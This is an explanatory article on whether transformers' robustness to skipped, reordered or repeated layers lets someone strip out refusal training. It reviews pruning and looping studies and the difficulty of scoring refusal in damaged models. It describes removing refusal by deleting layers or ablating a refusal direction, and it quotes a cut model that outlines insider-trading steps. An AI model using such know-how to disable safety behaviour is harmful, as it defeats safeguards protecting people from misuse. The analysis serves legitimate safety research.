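# Does transformers' tolerance of missing layers make their safety behavior easy to remove?

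## Layers, refusal and the argument that links them

Transformers are the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each one is a stack of layers (32 in the open model Llama2-7B, 80 in the largest Llama 2 model), and text passes through all of them each time the model produces a word. Researchers have found that a trained transformer often still works when they leave out some layers, change their order or run some of them twice. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies link refusal more strongly to some parts of the stack than to others. Together, these findings raise the worry that someone could remove the layers that refusal needs and keep nearly everything else the model can do.

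### How a vector moves through the layers

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers then revise that vector one after another. In a classical feed-forward network each layer's output replaces its input. A transformer layer instead computes a correction, and the model adds the correction to what was already there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

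$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is everything the layer computes, and $h_\ell$ is the vector that leaves. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe separately: attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, an output step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

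Applying the rule over and over gives a sum, for a model with $L$ layers:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Each layer's term depends on the vector that reaches it, so deleting a layer removes its own term and can also change the later ones. The vector after layer 6 is normally $h_4 + f_5(h_4) + f_6(h_4 + f_5(h_4))$. If we skip layer 5, it becomes $h_4 + f_6(h_4)$. Layer 5's term is gone, and layer 6 receives an input that it never received in training. A skip can therefore destroy a behavior either because the missing layer produced it or because a later layer depended on something the missing layer supplied.

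Skipping is the first of three operations that matter here. Swapping changes the order of the layers, so that the output of layer 4 goes through layer 6, then layer 5, then layer 7. Every layer still runs, but some get their inputs early or late. Repeating sends a layer's output back through the same layer, so the model adds a second correction computed from the already corrected vector. This can mean running one layer an extra time and keeping all the others, or it can mean replacing several consecutive middle layers with copies of the center one, which repeats one layer and deletes several. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) used the second method.

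None of these operations requires changing the model's weights, the numbers inside each layer. An engineer can skip a layer while the model runs, or delete it from the saved file to make the model smaller, which is called pruning. Both methods result in the same computation unless the engineer retrains the model afterwards.

Sun and colleagues use an analogy to explain why transformers might tolerate missing layers. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who pass along a canvas. Each painter can read a half-finished painting, and either adds a few strokes or passes it on untouched. Without one of the painters, the painting loses some details, such as wheels or birds, but is otherwise intact. They present the analogy as a tool for thinking, not a theory. In its terms, the worry about safety is that only one or two painters add the warning sign, and that the painting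 would otherwise be fine without them.

Most language models are ordinary transformers, in which each layer has its own weights and runs once. Recurrent-depth models are trained to run one block of weights several times in a row, and whoever runs the model can choose the number of passes, or loops.

### What refusal training changes

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency with further training. In the simplest version, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights until refusals become the likely replies. For *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) built a small training set of 1,200 such pairs, 600 ordinary instructions with answers, and 600 maths problems with worked solutions. They included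 the maths because a model trained only on one-line replies starts answering everything in one line. Larger developers also train on ratings of which replies are better.

This kind of training depends only on the model's output, so it rewards a refusal regardless of which layers produce it. Developers also normally run the model at full depth throughout training, so nothing in the training encourages it to keep refusing when a layer is missing.

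A model can answer a harmful request even when its internal state carries information that the request is harmful. Researchers can show that this information is distinct from whatever triggers a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the instruction. Harmful requests that the model answered tended to cluster with other harmful requests at the first token, but with other answered requests at the second.

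Because the clusters alone could be a coincidence, Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly. They gave the model harmless instructions followed by a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Shifting the internal state along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests tended to change the answer from no to yes. They also shifted it along the refusal direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that separates refused from answered prompts. This generally left the answer at no, even though the same shift makes the model refuse harmless requests. So the signals for harmfulness and refusal can change separately, at least in the chat models they tested.

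Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, give a reason to connect this with depth. They describe refusal as a chain in which some components respond to harmful words and others, mostly later in the model, turn that response into a refusal. The residual stream carries the signal between them. If the chain were broken in the middle, you would expect the model to detect harm but do nothing about it. Azizi and colleagues give an example from a recurrent-depth model cut to a single loop. Asked how to commit insider trading, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal and that it should give no usable information, but its reply outlined the steps, with a warning not to follow them.

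### The argument, and where it has a gap

The worry runs as follows:

1. Many of a transformer's layers are dispensable.
2. Refusal depends on a few layers.
3. Those few layers are among the dispensable ones.
4. So it is possible to remove refusal at little cost.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which does not follow from the first two. If a model has 32 layers, 20 of them dispensable, and refusal depends on four, all four could be among the 12 layers that the model needs. Removing refusal would then wreck the model. An overlap between the refusal layers and the dispensable ones is guaranteed only if refusal depends on at least 13 layers, and that would cast doubt on the second premise. Otherwise, experiments are needed to determine whether the two sets overlap.

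The premises also don't specify what a layer is "dispensable" for. The argument requires layers that are dispensable for everything except refusal, and pruning research gives little reason to think that a single list of such layers exists. *PCC* (2026), a paper on a pruning method, compares two common ways of finding redundant layers. One measures how far each layer turns the vector, and tends to select adjacent layers. The other measures how much worse the model predicts text without the layer, and tends to select scattered ones; its choices also shift with the sample of text. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) scores layers by their effect on task accuracy and finds the same sensitivity to the choice of examples.

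Whether a layer appears dispensable also depends on the test format. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on the same exam questions in different formats. Removing middle and deeper layers did substantial damage when the models had to write out an answer, but scoring the probabilities of the answer options did not reveal this damage. Models refuse by generating text, so a layer that seems dispensable on a multiple-choice test may still be needed for refusal, or for the long, competent answers that would make an unrefusing model dangerous.

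The second premise is also open to doubt. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that switches refusal on and off does not show that refusal depends on that direction alone, since other, undetected structures spread over several layers may do the same job. If so, a model might still refuse after losing a few layers.

### What counts as cheap

"At little cost" runs together three costs that can vary independently.

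If removing refusal also leaves a model unable to write a coherent paragraph, the model is of little use to anyone with bad intentions.

Finding the right change also takes effort. A 32-layer model has 32 ways to skip one layer and 35,960 ways to skip four, and each candidate has to be tested for its effect on refusal and on everything else. A good theory of where refusal arises would shorten the search. Without one, even a cut that barely reduces capability could take a lot of testing to find.

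Access is the third obstacle, and how much the other two matter depends on who is removing the layers. Someone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can skip, swap or repeat any layer. But they can also disable refusal by other means, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed, so for them deleting layers is a new danger only if it is easier or does less damage to the model than the alternatives.

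A company that serves a model to customers has the same access but a different motive. Fewer layers mean faster and cheaper answers, and Sun and colleagues suggest skipping layers to trade some accuracy for speed. Such a company might remove the layers behind refusal by accident. Azizi and colleagues have this case in mind, in which an operator reduces depth to meet a budget, checks that quality has held up, and does not repeat the safety tests. No search is involved, so the risk depends on how often an ordinary cost-saving cut also removes refusal.

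A user of a hosted model can only send text and cannot remove layers, so for that user the argument fails at its last step even if its premises are true. But if the company itself removed layers and this weakened refusal, every user gets the weakened version.

### Measuring refusal without being fooled

Testing the argument means measuring refusal before and after a change, and no single number will do. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The refusal gap, as Azizi and colleagues define it, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Here is an invented example, with 100 prompts of each kind:

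| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given real help | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 5 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Refusal weakened | 40 | 5 | 52 | 0.35 |
| Refuses almost everything | 98 | 93 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Writes gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The intact model fails to refuse ten harmful prompts but helps with only six, because four of its answers are off topic. The third model looks safer than the intact one on harmful compliance alone, but its refusal gap shows that it is useless. The measures have to be read together because the gap is also inadequate on its own. It is close to zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing, and it does not show that the gibberish in the last row is harmless.

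The outcome in that last row is also the hardest to score in practice, and cutting layers produces it often. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that pruned models often fall into repetition. Removing one layer from a Mistral model left its task scores intact but made it ramble after giving a valid answer.

The crudest way to score such text is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as a failure to refuse. Gibberish contains no apologies, so it counts as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) work, partly because getting past a model's safety training tends to make the model less capable. The error can be large even in an undamaged model. Nguyen, Menon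 and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to an unaltered Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each. Phrase matching counted at least one answer as successful for every request. A second model that judged the content did so for half of the requests, and the answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

Using a language model as the judge is better, but these judges are trained on well-formed answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automatic judges against 6,642 answers with human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all of those answers as harmful, which makes them an unusually hard sample. However, answers from a damaged model might also end up in such a sample.

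The judge can err in both directions. In one example from Azizi and colleagues, an answer about evading plagiarism detection degenerates into ".com" repeated about 180 times. Their judge marked it as harmful help because it stayed on topic and never refused. When they cut an ordinary transformer to a quarter of its layers, it produced strings of non-words, which the judge classified as refusals for harmful and harmless prompts alike. Taken at face value, the first result would suggest that removing layers had removed safety, and the second that it had improved safety.

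To address this, they discard broken answers before scoring, using two word counts that involve no judge. They drop an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences have already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its neighboring word pairs are the same word twice. This works well when few answers fail, but when most do, the remaining answers are an unrepresentative minority. For one shallow setting of Huginn-0125, a recurrent-depth model, harmful compliance was 38% over all 260 answers and 90% over the 42 that passed the filter. Neither number is very reliable, and any compliance rate from a heavily cut model should be reported with the share of answers that passed.

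Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal. The model writes nothing, so garbled output isn't a problem, but the comparison is a poor guide to what the model would do. On Ouro-1.4B, another recurrent-depth model, it favored the complying sentence for about nine in ten harmful prompts at full depth, yet the model refused about nine in ten when it wrote its own answers.

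## What transformers can still do when layers are skipped, reordered or repeated

The argument's first premise, that many layers are dispensable, rests on experiments unrelated to safety. Researchers skipped, reordered or repeated layers in trained models and measured what the models could still do. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, the models performed surprisingly well. Later work has mostly confirmed these results but shown that they depend heavily on the model and the test. A transformer that has lost some layers can usually still pick out a right answer, but it often can't calculate one.

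### Losing or swapping one layer

One of the first layer-deletion tests on a transformer appears in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Earlier work had found that residual networks, image models with the same additive design, keep working when a layer is deleted, and the test checked whether transformers do too. It measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

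In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which are older open models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn and, in separate tests, swapped each layer with its neighbor. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbors did less harm than deleting one of them.

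The layers at either end of the stack were different. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and left the model spreading its predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so the rest of the network can't use the current token without it. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

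These percentages describe one token at a time, on text that the model did not write. When a model writes an answer, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. If an altered model picks the same token as the original 95% of the time, you would expect the first difference after about 20 tokens, and at 72%, after three or four. Many differences are harmless, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. But a high score on single tokens doesn't guarantee that a long answer will still be correct.

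### Changing many middle layers at once

Sun and colleagues interfered with whole spans of layers, mainly in two models. They left the weights of Llama2-7B unchanged. The other model, BERT-Large, has 24 layers and reads text but doesn't generate it. Its standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so it could adapt. They tested Llama2-7B on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, pronoun puzzles, word prediction and math word problems. They rescaled each benchmark score so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the intact model's performance, then took the median.

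In each experiment they ran the outer layers normally and changed a span in the middle, which they then widened step by step. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

1. running the middle layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in for two more rounds
2. running the middle layers in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side just once
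5. skipping them
6. replacing all of them with copies of the center layer

The first five degraded the models gradually. So a layer in the wrong place is still better than no layer, which fits what Lad and colleagues saw with neighboring pairs of layers.

The benefit of extra rounds in the side-by-side version may come down to simple arithmetic. If $M$ layers all receive the same vector $h$ and the model averages their outputs, the result is

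$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell} f_\ell(h)$$

so each layer's correction shrinks to a fraction $1/M$ of its normal size. Running more rounds builds the corrections up again. On this account, wider spans should need more rounds, and Sun and colleagues did find that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, except when nearly the whole model ran in parallel.

Sun and colleagues got by far their worst results when they replaced the middle layers with copies of one layer. Scores quickly fell to the level of guessing, even though skipping the same layers removes just as much of the original computation. To see why, they compared the vectors inside the two versions of the model. After a skip, the vectors at different depths resembled each other in much the same pattern as in the intact model. With copies, each pass through the repeated layer pushed the vector further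 from the region where later layers normally receive their input, and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

The performance of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters declined at similar rates when the same share of their layers was skipped. Mistral-7B closely resembled Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was more fragile, especially to changes in layer order. Lad and colleagues had found Pythia models robust to a single swap, so a model that tolerates one swap may not tolerate a thorough shuffle.

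### Removing up to half the layers

The most quoted result comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They wanted to delete a block of consecutive layers for good, and chose the block that changed the direction of the residual stream the least. For a block of $n$ layers following layer $\ell$, the measure is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

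where $h_\ell$ is the vector entering the block and $h_{\ell+n}$ the vector leaving it. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. They computed it at the last token of each text, averaged over many texts, and cut the block with the smallest value.

They then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text. They used a form of LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each experiment needed only one 40-gigabyte graphics card.

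Gromov and colleagues tested the models mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, with four options per question. Scores stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to around 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The "up to half" figure in summaries of this work therefore applies only to the Llama 2 family. The larger Llama 2 models also held up better than the smallest one. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have less redundancy because developers train them on more text relative to their size, or that deeper models have more layers to spare.

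The smallest distances tended to lie between deep layers, so the paper also tested a cruder rule, which was to delete the deepest layers except the last one without measuring anything. Scores dropped quickly towards guessing before healing, but after healing this rule did almost as well as choosing layers by distance.

Gromov and colleagues also found that a single measure can miss the effects of pruning. As they removed layers, the healed models' loss, a measure of next-token prediction closely related to perplexity, rose slowly and smoothly, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. A pruned model can therefore predict ordinary text nearly as well as before even though its MMLU score has collapsed. At mild levels of pruning, the loss was already rising while MMLU scores stayed flat.

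### The price depends on the model and the layer

Those experiments suggested that removing a few layers does almost no harm. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured the harm more closely, without retraining. In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, removing any one of three middle layers raised perplexity by 5.1 to 6.5%. Removing two of them raised it by 11.8%, and removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% total of the three individual increases. Each missing layer changes the input to the layers after it, which makes the next removal more harmful.

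GPT-2-Medium is old and small, and its figure of 5 to 6% per layer doesn't hold for newer models. When Garcia removed single layers from Qwen3-8B, each removal degraded the model by between 2.5% and 73.9%, depending on the layer. The next table gives the rise in perplexity after removing the best set of layers that any selection method found, and after removing one randomly chosen set.

| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B (36 layers), best set | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), best set | Llama-3.1-8B, random set |
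|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 28.3% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 57.2% | 142.1% |

Five layers is less than a sixth of either model, yet removing them seriously damages prediction even when they are chosen well. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that half the layers do nothing. The two findings are compatible only because Gromov and colleagues retrained their models and scored them on multiple-choice questions.

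It is also hard to choose which layers to remove. One popular score, Block Influence, ranks layers by how little they change the vector passing through them, but later layers can depend heavily on a small change. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five layers chosen by this score raised perplexity by 765%, much more than removing the random set did.

Garcia compares two other ways of asking whether two layers are equivalent. Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's position, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange swaps the two, so that both still run. In each case Garcia measures how far the model's predictions move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For interchange, the distance between layers $i$ and $j$ is

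$$d_{\text{interchange}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $p$ gives the intact model's next-token probabilities for a prompt $x$, $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ gives those of the swapped model, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. For replacement, Garcia tries copying in both directions and keeps the worse result.

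Interchanging layers never disturbed a model more than replacing them did. That matches the ranking from Sun and colleagues, in which shuffled layers did well and copied layers did worst. But the two tests can lead to different choices of layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen using the interchange test degraded the model by 10.2%, compared with 48.1% for the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B the results were nearly the same, at 40.3% and 39.1%, so a pruning method tuned on Llama could easily do poorly on Qwen.

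The gain in speed is also modest. When Garcia rebuilt Qwen3-8B with one fewer layer, each pass took 2.6% less time and perplexity rose 2.5%. With five fewer layers, each pass took 12.6% less time and perplexity rose about 45%. An operator might accept the first trade-off, but the second looks poor unless retraining can repair the model.

### The verdict also depends on the test

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found large differences between tasks, as well as between written answers and multiple-choice scoring. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered scores by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. Removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. In a task where the model had to find the value stored under a given key, removing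 one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 0.8, while removing later layers had little effect.

Results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, were very different. The model has to write out its working, and in Qwen3-8B removing a single middle or deep layer could lower accuracy by more than 0.5. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* then examined one of these critical layers. The attention part of a layer consists of many small units, called heads, that work in parallel. Removing certain single heads from that layer lowered accuracy by about 0.6, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. So a model that tolerates the loss of most of its layers can still depend on a very small component for one skill.

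The sources disagree about some tasks, such as HellaSwag. Sun and colleagues class it as a "semantic" task that is relatively insensitive to the order of layers. Gromov and colleagues class it as reasoning, and found that performance on it fell with any amount of pruning in Llama-2-70B. The results may differ because Gromov and colleagues deleted whole blocks and used a different model, but "reasoning" is too loose a category to predict which tasks will suffer. The evidence on arithmetic is more consistent.

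### Arithmetic fails first

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, scores on GSM8K and the science questions fell most steeply under most of the changes. GSM8K was also the only benchmark that did not degrade gracefully when layers ran in parallel. In one example, a problem asks for the total price of three sets of clothes, and the altered Llama2-7B set up every step correctly but failed at the multiplication. It wrote that 3 × 16.50 is 50.50 instead of 49.50, and that 3 × 42 is 142 instead of 126.

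Pruned models make the same kind of mistake. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* gives an example in which a pruned model, solving a word problem about chickens, correctly works out that there are 32 birds each laying six eggs a day. It then calculates the daily total as 364 eggs instead of 192, and also multiplies 364 by seven incorrectly.

Failures like these might occur because calculation depends on the missing layers, or because small errors accumulate over a long answer. Gromov and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by having pruned versions of Llama-2-70B write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Scores held steady through a fair amount of pruning, as they had without written reasoning, whereas GSM8K scores began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. This suggests that calculation depends on the missing layers. The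 evidence is weak, though, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, leaving less room for pruning to lower it.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tests arithmetic without a long answer in which the model could lose track. It gives the model sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checks only whether the most likely next token is the correct digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still substantially reduced accuracy, at roughly the depths where GSM8K scores also fell. The models wrote mostly fluent text at these points, so losing the layer had damaged calculation itself.

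Removing layers harms code in a similar way. Without certain layers, Qwen-2.5-7B often closed a bracket with the wrong symbol, and one wrong symbol usually ruins a program or a calculation. Summaries of news articles, which can tolerate a clumsy word, stayed largely stable unless a removal damaged the model's writing in general. The layers responsible for the sharp drops differed between model families and between math and code, so no single list of them applies to every model and task.

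### What retraining brings back

A short round of training after pruning lets the remaining layers adjust to their altered inputs. When few layers are removed, this works well enough that the choice of layers hardly matters. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* removed a quarter of a model's layers and then fine-tuned it. Choosing layers by their effect on accuracy gave a normalized score of 60.5%, and choosing them by how little they changed the direction of the vector passing through them gave 59.6%. Random choices were competitive. When it removed half the layers, the choice mattered more, with scores of 42.2% for choosing by accuracy, 31.2% for choosing by vector direction and 20.5% for choosing at random. The paper used the test questions to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably a little too high.

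Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama2-7B on science questions improved the model when less than 30% of its layers were missing, but made it worse when more were missing.

The skills that models lose first when layers are removed also recover least after further training. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed 25% of the layers from several models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by their intact versions. This worked better than training on standard datasets. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

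A further experiment gave the pruned models every advantage. They trained on GSM8K's own practice problems, with all their weights free to change, and then took the GSM8K test:

| Model | Intact | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral-7B did even worse, reaching 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally. Llama and Qwen gained a lot, but both ended up well below their original scores even though they had been trained for this test.

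More training might close the gap, but results from one public model suggest it would take a lot. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and Nvidia trained it on about 94 billion tokens after the cut. With some further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, roughly half the original model's score, and it still couldn't reliably do single-digit sums. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* treats this result as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from the other pruned models in the share of layers removed, how they were chosen and the training that followed. Nvidia also reports better results after later training stages that the released version didn't go through. A company with enough data and computing power may well be able to restore a heavily pruned model, but someone with one graphics card probably can't, at least for mathematics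 and code.

### Running layers more than once

A model that can do without a layer may not benefit from running it twice. When Sun and colleagues repeated layers two or three times without dropping any, the model performed worse than normal, even though it was doing more computation per token. This is a better test of repetition than their copied layers, where each extra pass replaced a different layer.

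Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found a way around the problem. Take a block of middle layers and call its whole computation $g$, so that a vector $x$ goes in and $g(x)$ comes out. Running the block twice in the naive way gives $g(g(x))$, which adds roughly two full corrections where the later layers expect one. Chen and colleagues instead take $K$ smaller steps:

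$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \frac{g(x)-x}{K}$$

With two steps, the model moves halfway from $x$ to $g(x)$, runs the block again from there, and moves halfway towards the new output. The total change is about as large as in one normal pass, but the second step is computed from the result of the first. The idea comes from numerical analysis, where many short steps follow a curve more accurately than one long step. The version that worked best also mixes the result with the block's ordinary output, which keeps it close to what the later layers received in training.

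In a toy network, eight naive passes raised the average error from 0.015 to 335, while eight damped steps raised it to only 1.04. Even the damped loop was worse than no loop, so damping mainly limits the harm from looping.

On real models the gains were small. Most of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark were positive or neutral, and the largest gain that Chen and colleagues highlight was 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a harder version of MMLU. Looping four middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised its average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73. Layers can be repeated without harming performance only in a narrow window in the middle of the stack, which fits what the deletion experiments found about the two ends.

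Repeating layers takes more care in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends every token to only a few of them. If the model repeats a whole block of layers, each token's vector has changed slightly by the second pass and may go to different experts. Repeating each layer before moving to the next avoids this, because the choice of experts can stay fixed. On a set of science questions, repeating the whole block lowered Moonlight-16B's score by 1.45 points, while repeating layer by layer raised it by 0.51.

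Even a small gain would be attractive if it came free, but repetition costs time on every token. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, point out that running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the cost of each token by

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

Repeating nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers in a loop increases the computation per token by 25%. Researchers argue that a loop should therefore outperform two alternatives: the same model with the same training and no loop, and the best other use of the extra computation, such as letting the model write longer answers.

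Repeating some of Qwen3-8B's layers in a loop, without any training, didn't clearly improve its accuracy. Its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Both gains could be due to chance, although the GSM8K gain was close to statistically significant. The larger Qwen3-14B, without a loop, scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about a third more computing time than the looped model.

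Sukthanker and Cameron also trained loops into Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, while turning them from plain text predictors into models that reason step by step. Each looped model had a twin that saw the same data in the same order. These are the average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 after a short round of training:

| Model size | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
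| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model benefited. Part of its gain came from finishing more of its answers, since small models often repeat themselves until they reach the output limit. A rule that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer raised the unlooped version's score to about 54%, well above the looped version without the rule. When both versions used the rule, the looped one still scored higher, 57.3% to 54.8%, with no more computation. Comparing them without the rule therefore overstates the benefit of looping at this size.

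Sukthanker and Cameron also used harder mathematics and science tests, because the larger models may have had little room left to improve on GSM8K. The 4-billion-parameter model did have room to improve on these tests, since the unlooped 9-billion model beat it by 6 to 13 points, but looping changed its score by less than a point on each. Their loops saw at most about half a billion tokens during this kind of training, and models trained to loop on hundreds of billions of tokens do make use of the extra passes. Repeating a few middle layers of an ordinary trained transformer is mostly harmless, but it rarely helps enough to justify the extra time.

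The main results compare as follows. "Retrained" means that the model had further training after the change.

| Operation | Model | What survived | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer or swap two neighbors (Lad and colleagues) | GPT-2, Pythia | 72–95% of next-token accuracy | Nearly everything, if the first layer was involved |
| Skip, shuffle, reverse or parallelize middle layers (Sun and colleagues) | Llama2-7B, BERT-Large | Most benchmarks, with a gradual decline | Math word problems, fastest of all |
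| Replace middle layers with copies of the center one (Sun and colleagues) | Llama2-7B, BERT-Large | Very little once the span grew | Scores fell quickly to guessing |
| Remove up to about half the layers, retrained (Gromov and colleagues) | Llama-2-70B | Multiple-choice exam scores | Math word problems and HellaSwag, from the first cut |
| Remove one to three layers (Garcia) | GPT-2-Medium | Most predictive ability | Perplexity up 5–6% for one layer and 22% for three |
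| Remove one middle or deep layer (*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*) | Qwen3-8B | Multiple-choice scores | Up to half or more of all GSM8K problems, for certain layers |
| Remove layers, retrained on GSM8K (*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*) | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% on GSM8K | 28 points compared with the intact model |
| Repeat four middle layers in damped steps (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Everything, with a gain of 0.55 points | Nothing on average, but 28 points if all layers loop |
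| Repeat a middle block, retrained (Sukthanker and Cameron) | Qwen3.5, three sizes | Accuracy, with a gain of 4 points at 0.8 billion parameters | About 25% more computation per token, for no gain in the larger models |

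## Why missing layers do little harm on average, and why refusal may be an exception

Most explanations of why transformers tolerate missing layers start from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Because layers only add to this vector, the information already in it still reaches later layers when one is missing. Other explanations concern the remaining layers, which may do similar work, change the vector very little, or compensate for the missing one. Researchers developed these ideas to explain general performance, and whether they also apply to refusal depends on how a model spreads refusal over its layers.

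### Many paths through the same layers

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) analyzes residual connections in image classifiers. At each layer, information can go through the layer's computation or pass around it. Three layers therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and $n$ layers give $2^n$. Deleting one layer removes the half of these paths that go through it. VGG, an older image classifier without residual connections, has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

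To test this, Veit and colleagues trained a 15-layer VGG network and a residual network with 54 removable blocks to classify small images, then deleted single layers or blocks without retraining. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance, while deleting one block barely affected the residual network unless that block was one of the few that also shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number, yet the error rate was only around 20%. Errors increased smoothly as more blocks were deleted or shuffled, much as a committee's average judgment gets slightly worse with each member who leaves.

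Training also relies mostly on fairly short paths. More than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the training signal fades with each block, and paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to training. That may be why the trained network depends so little on all 54 blocks running in sequence.

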